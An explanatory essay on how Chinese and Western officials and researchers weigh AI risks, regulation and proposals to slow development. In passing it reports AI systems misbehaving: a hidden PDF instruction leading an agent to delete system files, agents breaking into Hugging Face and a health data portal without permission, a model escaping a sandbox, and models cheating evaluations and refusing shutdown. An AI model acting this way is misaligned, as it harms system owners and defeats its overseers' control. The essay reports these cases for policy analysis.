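Zhang Bo worries about people who lose money, and Bender and her colleagues worry about readers who can't tell what a text is worth. Chinese officials may want to protect the government. Kyle Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese policymakers don't want AI to produce deepfakes of political leaders or the "wrong" statements about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. Deepfakes deceive people, but officials may object to a statement about Tiananmen because it is true. A Chinese official and a Western researcher who both want to stop "harmful content" may therefore disagree about much of what that includes.

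### Emotional dependence on chatbots

A chatbot is available at any hour, rarely sounds impatient and can agree with whatever its user says. A lonely person may come to prefer it to friends, and a company that earns more when people chat longer has little reason to discourage this.

The best-known Western experiment on chatbot dependence is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and dependence and spent less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more.

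The Beijing panel didn't discuss dependence, but two of its members disagreed about emotion in machines. Li called emotion a phenomenon of life that machines can't reproduce, while Zhang Hongjiang thought AI might learn to simulate it from enough data. Simulated emotion can be enough to create dependence, since a teenager can become attached to a program that feels nothing, as long as it responds as a caring friend would. Chan reports that Chinese policymakers worry about psychological dependence and children's safety, and China already limits how humanlike chatbots may be.

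### Misuse for cyberattack

Breaking into a computer system means finding a weakness, writing a program to exploit it and often combining several such steps, which used to take a skilled team. In his essay, as reproduced by the financial site JRJ, Chen warns that AI greatly reduces the skill and money required. He names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and describes a new stage in which AI both attacks and defends.

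A small team of programmers in California then gave Beijing a concrete example. According to Gulf News' *AI agents acting without oversight 'would rank very high'*, they said they had used AI to build a "worm" (a program that spreads by itself) that could easily compromise millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. They didn't release it.

An attacker can also use a victim's own AI against them. Wang and Wu describe a controlled test, published in 2024, in which the security researcher Jason Martin hid instructions in a PDF. An AI agent that could operate a computer read the file and deleted system files. Nobody had to break into the computer, because its user had already given the agent permission to act.

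Zhang Hongjiang has become more concerned about the misuse of open models, whose developers publish the trained weights for others to download. In 2024 he argued that open models are easier to inspect. In September 2026 he told Yicai that they are also easier to fine-tune, and so to misuse. Both points are right, since people can download a model either to inspect it or to misuse it.

### Whether China puts present harms first

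Chan argues that Chinese policymakers worry more about political and social risks than about human extinction, mainly because they believe runaway AI self-improvement is still far off. Brian Tse, head of the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, told Gulf News that Chinese policy focuses on "real, present-day harms to society and people". He thinks the Chinese government sees AI as something like electricity or the car, very useful and manageable through regulation.

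The rules now in force support them. Chan points out that most new public models in China must pass tests before release, and that companies must label AI-generated content. Both men also say that priorities are changing. Chan notes that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July 2026, and Tse says that recent incidents and the speed of AI development have made such dangers a higher priority.

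Chen's essay of 13 September 2026 is a good test of the claim because it lists six risks, which Lianhe Zaobao gives in order:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, threatening "political security".
2. AI makes cyberattacks easier and cheaper.
3. Secrets leak, partly because Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
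4. Certain countries (he clearly means the United States) use their lead in AI to restrict other countries' technology.
5. AI disrupts the way society is governed, through biased algorithms, misuse of personal data and laws that lag behind.
6. AI changes warfare.

Chen's essay doesn't mention human extinction, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. That fits Chan's account. The essay fits Tse's less well, because Chen is mostly concerned with threats to the state, and the risk that deals most with harms to individuals is fifth on his list of six. Job loss and dependence on chatbots aren't on the list. Thorbecke describes his top concern as social stability, but "political security" is a narrower idea that centres on the Communist Party's rule.

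The order may also reflect Chen's job more than China's priorities. A minister of state security is supposed to list threats to the state, and Chinese security doctrine treats political security as the foundation of all other security. Officials with other jobs have raised other dangers. In March 2026 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called for more training to prepare graduates for the new technology, and the senior economic official Han Wenxiu promised to support employment and improve income distribution, according to Sing Tao. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("Cyberspace Administration: AI currently faces five main security risks") reports that the Cyberspace Administration presented its own list of five risks twelve days before Chen's essay appeared. Chan adds that a senior official at the agency recently warned of "extreme loss of control". Chinese policy does seem to put present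 harms first, but officials differ on which of them to emphasize.

### Whether Chinese researchers agree with officials

Chen's list of dangers begins with enemies who use AI deliberately, but Zhang Hongjiang is most afraid of well-meant systems that cause damage nobody expected. He told Yicai that this is one of three ways AI can do harm, along with misuse by bad people and malicious design. He considered the July attack on Hugging Face important because nobody had designed the model to do harm, not because of the damage it did.

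Zhang also wants developers to spend more on safety. He told the 2024 panel he had heard that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment goes to safety, and asked whether AI developers shouldn't spend 10% or 15%, since AI too might cause human extinction. In September 2026 he said that funding for AI safety research was still far from enough, and that developers should put more effort into testing whether models are reliable and less into making them more capable.

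The 95% figure is poorly supported. Zhang gave it second-hand in 2024, and in the 2026 interview it was the reporter's guess. His argument doesn't depend on it. A 10% target would be hard to enforce, though, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company could therefore reach the target partly by relabelling work it was already doing.

Some Chinese economists warn about both job losses and loss of control of AI. Wang Jie of the Shenzhen Data Economy Research Institute warned in November 2026 against underestimating the disappearance of junior jobs, unequal opportunity or the risk of losing control of AI, according to Caixin. In December Jia Kang, a former head of the finance ministry's research institute, told Caixin that AI was already hurting employment and that people must also take the extreme risks of a "singularity" seriously.

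None of these people put political security first. This suggests that researchers and officials rank risks differently, but reporters had mostly asked about employment or AI safety, and a few interviews can't establish the priorities of a whole profession. The two groups may be closer on surveillance. Chen's six risks don't include surveillance by the Chinese government, and in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers educated in China considered surveillance a less important problem than those educated in Europe did.

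### What a German-Chinese study found

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 people in Germany with 60 in China. Each person rated 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, about what AI might do in the next decade. They judged how likely, risky and beneficial each development was, and how good or bad it was overall.

German participants were generally more cautious, and Chinese participants more optimistic about the benefits to society. But risk counted almost as much as benefit in the Chinese participants' overall judgements (weights of −0.46 and +0.48). Among the Germans, benefit counted about twice as much as risk (+0.72 and −0.34).

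Brauner and colleagues set out to measure public perceptions of AI and did not select people for their knowledge of it. A researcher who has tried to make a model refuse dangerous requests may judge the risks quite differently from someone who only uses it. The study is weak evidence even about the public, because both groups were convenience samples (people who were easy to reach) and each statement received only about 11 German and 13 Chinese ratings on average.

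### Western researchers who start with present harms

Many Western researchers share the priorities that Chan and Tse attribute to Beijing, though usually for different reasons. Chen wants to protect a powerful institution, whereas Bender, Gebru and their co-authors were criticising such institutions when they responded to the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause. They objected that the letter concentrated on hypothetical future dangers, and they wanted attention on harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and flooding the internet with synthetic text.

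Wang and Wu make a similar complaint about the accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. They write that the accord deals mainly with risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that it leaves out jobs and the distribution of income.

The case for starting with present harms is that researchers can measure them, identify the victims and see whether a remedy works. But if people wait until they can measure a loss of control, they may be unable to reverse it. Some remedies could address both kinds of risk. Wang and Wu propose that an AI agent with access to a bank account should need separate permission to read the balance, suggest a payment and make it. These limits would protect a customer from a thief who has hijacked the agent, and would also restrict an agent that had begun to pursue its own goal.

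## Who should govern AI, and whether to slow it down

Someone has to decide when an AI agent needs permission to act, and check that the company selling it complies. In the United States and Europe, AI companies wrote the first rules on catastrophic risk for themselves, and legislators have since turned parts of those rules into law. China's government began with binding rules on what chatbots may tell the public, and has addressed loss of control over AI mostly through nonbinding guidance.

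### Company promises and the laws that followed

Western companies make their promises in frontier safety policies. A company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, describes how it will test for them, and commits to safeguards for each. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company might have to guard it more strictly against theft and limit who could use it. The policy researcher Holden Karnofsky has argued that people who disagree about whether such a model is close can still agree on what to do if it arrives.

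*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' frontier safety policies with Chinese regulation. This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who surveyed researchers in 2019. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish their own, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Three of the 20, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were Chinese. None of these three has published a policy, and neither have five of the other 17.

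A company can also withdraw its promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It argued that one company can't solve a collective problem by stopping alone. A policy director at METR feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which the danger grows in steps too small to alarm anyone. Companies do sometimes hold a model back. In September OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed internal tests of safety and alignment, according to Xinhua. But OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders had to trust it at every stage.

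Legislators have begun to reduce that dependence on trust. California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical, but repeat offenders can face a penalty of up to $3 million, compared with $1 million in California. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the binding AI Act. Signatories must describe at least one level of capability that no current model has reached and estimate when their models might exceed it, which gives governments time to prepare.

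These laws still let companies choose most of their own thresholds, so a cautious company may face stricter limits than a careless one. Both must now follow what they publish.

### Registration and testing in China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register any public chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. The model must also pass a security assessment before release. The company has to show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reasonably reliable. In a *Financial Times* column, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America writes that the official review is mainly meant to check that models comply with censorship.

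The table compares these rules with the Western ones, using details from Zhang and colleagues.

| Rule | Start | Main duty | Main dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | August 2023 | Register and pass an assessment before public release | Banned content, discrimination, unfair business practices, unreliable service |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Adopt a safety framework before selling a model; report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, manipulation |
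| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report imminent danger to life within 24 hours | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control |

A Chinese model could pass its assessment and still give useful advice to someone making a biological weapon, because the assessment mostly concerns other harms. Regulators have considered changing this. In February 2024, those drafting a national standard on generative AI told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The version issued in April 2025 has 31 categories of risk, which Zhang and colleagues describe as covering content, discrimination,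 commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.

The Chinese system's advantage is speed. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies. China's computer emergency response team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails or production data. In May the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the guidelines also say users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

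Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment describes this as a shift from regulating what AI says to regulating what it does, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). It also fits the "agile governance" long recommended by Xue Lan, who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Xue and his co-authors argue that bureaucracies respond too slowly to new technology, so officials should match the tool to each type of risk and revise the rules often. But regulators usually need an incident to respond to, and a loss of control might not leave them time to revise the rules.

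Some Chinese rules go further than Western ones. Sacks reports that companies removed AI agents from app stores because they worried about complying with new rules on companion chatbots. She adds that in September the Supreme People's Court ruled that the makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harms that no official has thought of yet. But it works poorly for a catastrophe, because a court can't make a company pay for more damage than the company is worth.

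### What Chinese companies have published

Chinese companies have made many promises about AI safety but published little evidence of keeping them. Seventeen of them signed the pledge of December 2024, promising to test models before release and throughout their use. An updated pledge in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and attracted five new companies. But Concordia AI examined 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results.

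The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western policy is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025 as an example for other developers. The framework proposes two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add safeguards and oversight before continuing. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk and can lead to restrictions on further development or release. In biology, a model crosses a red line if it makes harmful agents easier to obtain and spread.

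A developer following this framework would estimate a model's abilities before training it, test them before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. The framework suggests several biology tests, including WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. Question sets like this are cheap and easy to repeat, but a model that answers them well may still be unable to guide an amateur through the laboratory work. To find out whether it can, researchers have to compare how people perform a related task with and without the model's help.

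Zhang and colleagues want regulators to combine the two systems by requiring a company to adopt a frontier safety policy and pass tests for dangerous abilities before it can register a model. This would be a fairly small change to the current procedure, and it would stop a company from signing a pledge and then publishing nothing. They admit that safety policies work best against foreseeable, measurable dangers, that companies may under-report problems, and that officials may impose rigid rules.

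Registration would also come too late if a model became dangerous while a lab was using it only to build its successor, because only services offered to the public have to be registered. Z.ai's self-training system could therefore come close to a red line on loss of control without any official seeing a test result. OpenAI and Anthropic have set thresholds for AI that automates AI research, which cover this case at least in their written policies.

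### Three editions of one framework

Chinese official texts about loss of control have become more specific since 2024. The change is clearest in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national cybersecurity standards committee issues under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Journalists usually attribute the framework to the Administration, but Xinhua's notice of the newest edition lists research institutes and companies among the drafters. The framework isn't binding, and it represents the agreed view of many organisations more than a decision by China's leaders.

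China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, says it is impossible to rule out a future AI that would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The Straits Times calls this the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in such a document. Version 2.0, published a year later, adds that AI might first make a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence. It also adds the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website says is meant to guard against threats to human survival.

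The third edition came out on 14 September 2026. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint (2026) quotes the previous year's scenario and notes that the new edition describes AI as increasingly able to act on people's behalf, affect the physical world and deceive. The Korean outlet OhmyNews reports that the drafters discuss cases in which models cheated in evaluations and refused to shut down. They propose that every agent have its own identity, as few permissions as possible, and a person's approval for high-risk actions. They also propose that companies cancel an agent's credentials and stop any remaining processes when they retire it.

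Engineers can test whether an agent resists being switched off much more easily than they can test whether it is self-aware. The change between 2024 and 2026 is therefore bigger than it would seem from comparing alarming phrases.

The framework also lists export controls that cut China off from supplies as an "inherent" safety risk of AI, alongside dangers such as unreliable models. OhmyNews finds that the framework contains all the catastrophic risks that worry Americans, as well as others, including American policy. Given that overlap, OhmyNews draws too neat a contrast when it concludes that Americans see the danger as technology escaping human control, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of the state and society.

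### Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* article

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He then opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above another's. Chen Zhimin quotes the passage in *People's Daily*.

Xi had already asked for the three practical measures (monitoring, early warning and emergency response) at the Politburo session in April 2025. His goal then was AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. "Under human control" is a little stronger, since an engineer might call a factory robot controllable without having loss of control in mind. In the passage Chen quotes, Xi doesn't mention extinction or describe how AI might escape. Mint is almost certainly right to read the sentence about national security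 as a veiled attack on the American ban on selling advanced chips to China. But Chinese regulators have been writing rules on the subject of the first sentence for two years, so it shouldn't be treated as mere cover for the second.

In an interview with Lin and Chen in *From digital to embodied intelligence*, Gong Ke highlighted a question from the same speech: "How to get along with thinking machines?" He saw it as a question for the whole world. He spoke mostly about sharing AI's benefits fairly, which fits his view that China should put practical AI before AGI.

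The most alarming passage so far appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, in an article signed Qing Yuan. Qing writes that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. This warning closely resembles those of American safety researchers.

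The sentence is a small part of a long article and follows passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing then turns to inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87% of large models and 91% of venture capital for AI. He blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. He wants red lines, but also room for industry to experiment, and he never suggests slowing AI development. He recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, although this would be a slow way to reach an agreement on a danger he considers so serious.

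Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a publication, according to Thibodeau. Thibodeau adds two cautions: some readers may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The looser reading makes little difference here, because the same sentence mentions conflicting goals and human survival. The first caution matters more. Earlier official material had already linked loss of control to human survival, so the main news is where the idea appeared and the claim that models "already" show signs of escape. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in a shorter piece that left out the criticism of export controls, so the editors apparently didn't consider the warning a mistake.

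### The case for slowing down

Amodei argued in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026 that AI developers should slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and eventually cooperating with other countries, including China.

A slower pace would give researchers time to understand one model before they build the next, and give governments time to write rules for it. The benefit depends on how people use that time. Testing and security work could prevent an accident, but if companies just stockpile chips, the next jump in capability might be larger.

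Others in American AI agreed at least in part. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that progress "should be slower", and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Hubinger's figure is a strong reason to slow down for anyone who accepts it. If a one-year delay reduced that risk by a tenth, it would save more than 80 million lives on average, though this estimate doesn't count people who would die because a new medicine came a year late.

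Amodei limits his proposal because, he writes, American companies can't slow down by more than their lead over China without letting Chinese projects overtake them. Suppose the Americans are *L* months ahead and both sides have been advancing at the same speed. If the Americans slow to a fraction *f* of that speed while the Chinese maintain it, the lead lasts *L* / (1 − *f*) months. A six-month lead would last two years at three-quarters speed, one year at half speed, and six months during a complete pause. These figures probably understate how long the lead would last, because Chinese labs learn a good deal from American models and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly.

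To gain more room to slow down, Amodei wants to "keep democracies’ AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", partly through export controls on chips. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable slowing down. None had a clear answer, and she concludes that they simply want it to be larger. People there also hope to widen the lead by advancing American AI faster, including through recursive self-improvement, the work that advocates of pacing most want to slow.

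Qian thinks fear of losing to China is largely a psychological problem. China's larger electricity supply, often cited as an advantage, can't make up for missing chips, and a slowdown wouldn't let China turn it into a lead. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but almost two-thirds of its consumption is industrial. The argument that China has more data is also getting weaker as labs put more effort into the later stages of training, which need specialised material such as practice tasks. One estimate she cites puts those stages at 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and 55% by late 2026. Chinese labs are still buying this specialised material.

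She argues convincingly that a short, moderate slowdown wouldn't let China take the lead. Her argument is less reassuring about a long slowdown, because a chip shortage that lasts two years could still end within ten.

### Why China's labs and officials object

Mint reports that some engineers at China's leading labs regard an AI apocalypse as a first-world problem. Their models are months behind American ones, and the engineers have seen less behaviour that frightens them. Qian, quoted in the report, thinks that people at American labs may see more dangerous things, and that Chinese researchers are less in the habit of assessing AI's effects on society.

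That explains why Chinese engineers are calmer, but it is a poor reason to ignore the risk. A model can be dangerous even if a rival's is more capable, and a lab six months behind will reach today's frontier in about six months. There is evidence that Chinese labs already have similar problems. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox at the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. The same month, Z.ai said it had matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding security flaws.

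Chip controls are a stronger objection. Some analysts already consider them a form of pacing that America has imposed on China alone, The News International reports. Amodei wants to keep the controls and get China's cooperation, which to Beijing looks like a request to accept a second limit from the people who set the first. The controls make sense to him as insurance in case China refuses, but they also make refusal more likely. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, because it sees AI as essential to its sovereignty.

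Many Chinese commentators also suspect the motives behind the proposal, and Amodei has given them reasons to. He wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world, and his company, Anthropic, was preparing to go public at the time. The Western columnist Thorbecke calls "pace the frontier" a hollow phrase too. However, outside evaluators could find problems at Anthropic whatever the company's motives, and China could ask for the same access to American labs as a condition of its own cooperation. China hasn't proposed putting evaluators inside companies, although its standards allow developers to hire outside assessors.

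Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory and a member of a national advisory committee on AI in China, told a forum in Hong Kong that development is the main thing and that worries shouldn't hold it back. He made this case without mentioning America. According to the Russian agency SIA, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, he would make one exception, restricting systems that might exceed their designed limits or change their own goals. If AI that improves itself might change its goals, this exception would cover research on self-improving AI, which Z.ai and Anthropic both consider the most important research.

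Others in China disagree with Gao. Zeng Yi would rather slow down than risk irreversible harm, and more than a quarter of respondents to the 2023 Chinese survey supported a pause. But neither Zeng nor those respondents run a frontier lab. Tang Jie, who founded one, has promised to invest in understanding how AI reaches its decisions while he pursues AI that can improve itself. He is assuming that safety research can keep up without a slowdown in AI development.

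### The foreign ministry's two replies

On 14 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to the American warnings by calling the talk of slowing down "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. But the next day, according to PTI, the ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that AI's speed made it important to strengthen safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could solve the problem alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role.

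News reports often quote only the first of the ministry's two replies. Together they show that the ministry rejects an American plan for the pace of AI without denying the danger. The researcher Gabriel Wagner sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume. Both worry about loss of control, but they disagree about who should act on it. Amodei starts with companies and democracies, while the Chinese government wants governments to decide through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body founded in Shanghai in 2026.

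President Trump also opposes a slowdown, and that month he called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax". On whether to slow AI down, the two governments were closer to each other than Trump was to the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. But Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams.

### What scientists agreed on

Chinese and Western scientists had reached agreements of their own well before these arguments. Senior researchers from both sides meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and one of these meetings produced the Beijing statement of March 2024 that warned of catastrophic risks. Its signatories also proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive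 its makers about any of this.

Researchers in both countries had a common list of red lines, but nobody had the authority to enforce it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was at least close to crossing the line on cyberattacks. The line on self-improvement is weak for a different reason. Anthropic and Z.ai can both claim to respect it because their engineers approve what their agents do.

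In September 2024 the group met in Venice. Zhang and colleagues report that Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan were among those who asked governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". By December China's cybersecurity standards committee had drafted a guide to emergencies involving generative AI, and in February 2025 the government listed AI alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its national emergency plan. Xue advises the government, so he may well have helped to spread the idea, but China has planned for emergencies in this way since the early 2000s and might have extended the system to AI without him.

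The boldest joint demand was the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Zhang Yaqin all signed it. Yao's and Zhang's signatures are good evidence that some of China's most senior computer scientists would accept a limit on AI, not just more safety research, but they don't show that Chinese labs would accept one. A year later, Z.ai was raising money for self-training, and Ansari was still asking Congress for a ban on superintelligence.

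### The talks of September and November 2026

Trump and Xi's governments reached a narrower agreement in late September. Xinhua reports that they will hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel resembles the preparedness the scientists in Venice wanted. It also goes further than the *Qiushi* article did two months later, because an AI incident such as an escaped agent is a more sensitive subject than disaster relief.

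The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. Thibodeau notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Bessent's point is clear enough for military officers to follow, but "joint guardrails" could mean anything from a list of forbidden uses to limits on training, and the two governments could easily have different things in mind.

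The incident channel may be the most useful result, but governments can only use it to share what they know. In June an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Australia's national health insurance system without permission and opened files that were not public. The Australian government said OpenAI did not tell it until September. If American companies take as long to tell Washington that an agent has entered a Chinese system, Beijing will probably find the agent before Washington can warn it.

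## How researchers speak to the public and to governments

Governments can't see most of what happens inside AI laboratories, so they depend heavily on what researchers choose to tell them. Western researchers often speak to the public first, through essays, open letters, interviews and sometimes resignations. Chinese researchers more often speak in state media interviews, at conferences, on the committees that draft technical rules, and in closed briefings.

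### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. The Chinese outlet Zimubang pointed out that earlier warnings had come mostly from safety staff, whereas Coxon's job was to speed up AI development.

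He criticised the two companies for different reasons, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All*. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they must get there first because nobody else would be careful. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

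Coxon also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*. He objected to the race itself and to the corners he expects companies to cut as it gets closer. He is therefore a good source on what his colleagues fear, but he did not reveal any particular wrongdoing.

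Two senior colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's scalable oversight work, said employees tended to be more worried the more senior they were, according to Huanqiu, the website of the state-run *Global Times*. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter in July asking the American government for rules to slow AI development.

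### How Chinese media covered the resignation

Chinese coverage of Coxon was quick and mostly straightforward. Huanqiu's report of 9 September relayed an article by the American outlet Axios, including its point that the researchers weren't describing an imminent threat. It also mentioned critics who think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations. Cailianshe, a financial news service, explained "p(doom)" and listed estimates from several well-known people, but warned that there is no standard method for producing them.

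Some writers commented on the resignation as well as reporting it. 尹 (2026), in *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职* ("Anthropic researcher resigns over fears of losing control of AGI"), took Coxon seriously but asked whether Anthropic would keep its safety promises once they became expensive, since it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026) ("Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that the AI race is 'betting the lives of all humanity'") described a prisoner's dilemma in which each company fears that slowing down would give the lead to a less careful rival. The article called extinction within ten years a highly disputed personal judgement.

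The most careful piece was 爱范儿's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) ("Anthropic researcher's resignation floods feeds; seven AI experts warn in four days that AI may wipe out humanity"). It argued that leaving a company makes people listen to a researcher but doesn't prove him right. The seven experts had different fears. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind because he worried about a few laboratories gaining too much power, which could happen even if AI always obeyed orders.

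State media became much more hostile after Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing AI on 12 September. In an editorial, the *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Two days before the editorial, a news story in the same newspaper had presented Coxon as angry about American companies' unrestrained competition. Editorials are more opinionated than news stories, but the two men had also asked for different things. Coxon mainly blamed American companies, while Amodei also wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China. Chinese state media evidently tolerated talk of extinction, at least when it reflected badly on American companies.

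### Zheng Nanning briefs the Politburo

Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured to the Politburo on AI on 25 April 2025. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) states that he explained the subject and made suggestions, and that the members listened and discussed it. Almost everything else in the official account is about Xi Jinping's remarks, and the Party did not publish the lecture.

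An anonymous writer for ChinaTalk describes how such sessions work. Party officials choose an expert and help him fit the lecture to the leader's priorities, with as many as three rehearsals. A professor who lectured in 2013 said he needed more than three months to prepare. The sessions usually broadcast views the leader already holds, so even the full text of Zheng's lecture might not show what he would have said on his own.

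In earlier public comments, Zheng called AI a double-edged sword and said he wanted philosophers and lawyers to help deal with its risks. But he also listed self-awareness and emotion in machines among the field's great challenges, as something for researchers to achieve. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, by contrast, considers machine consciousness a potential catastrophe.

Xi told the session that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, who work with Concordia AI, wrote in DigiChina that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks unprecedented. They thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the session had covered the dangers of the most advanced systems. Helen Toner of CSET saw less interest in recent AI, partly because Zheng specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition. Xi named no specific danger, so his remarks fit either reading.

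Scientists may have influenced Xi's description of AI as a possible "international public good". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment traces the phrase to the statement that Chinese and Western scientists made in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk's writer also finds a link plausible but points out that the scientists were describing AI *safety*, which benefits everyone by reducing shared dangers. Xi was describing AI itself, in a passage about helping poorer countries use it.

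Provincial leaders then hurried to show they agreed with Xi, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*. A suggestion that gets into his remarks can therefore spread through the whole government, but under his name, and outsiders can seldom tell who first made it.

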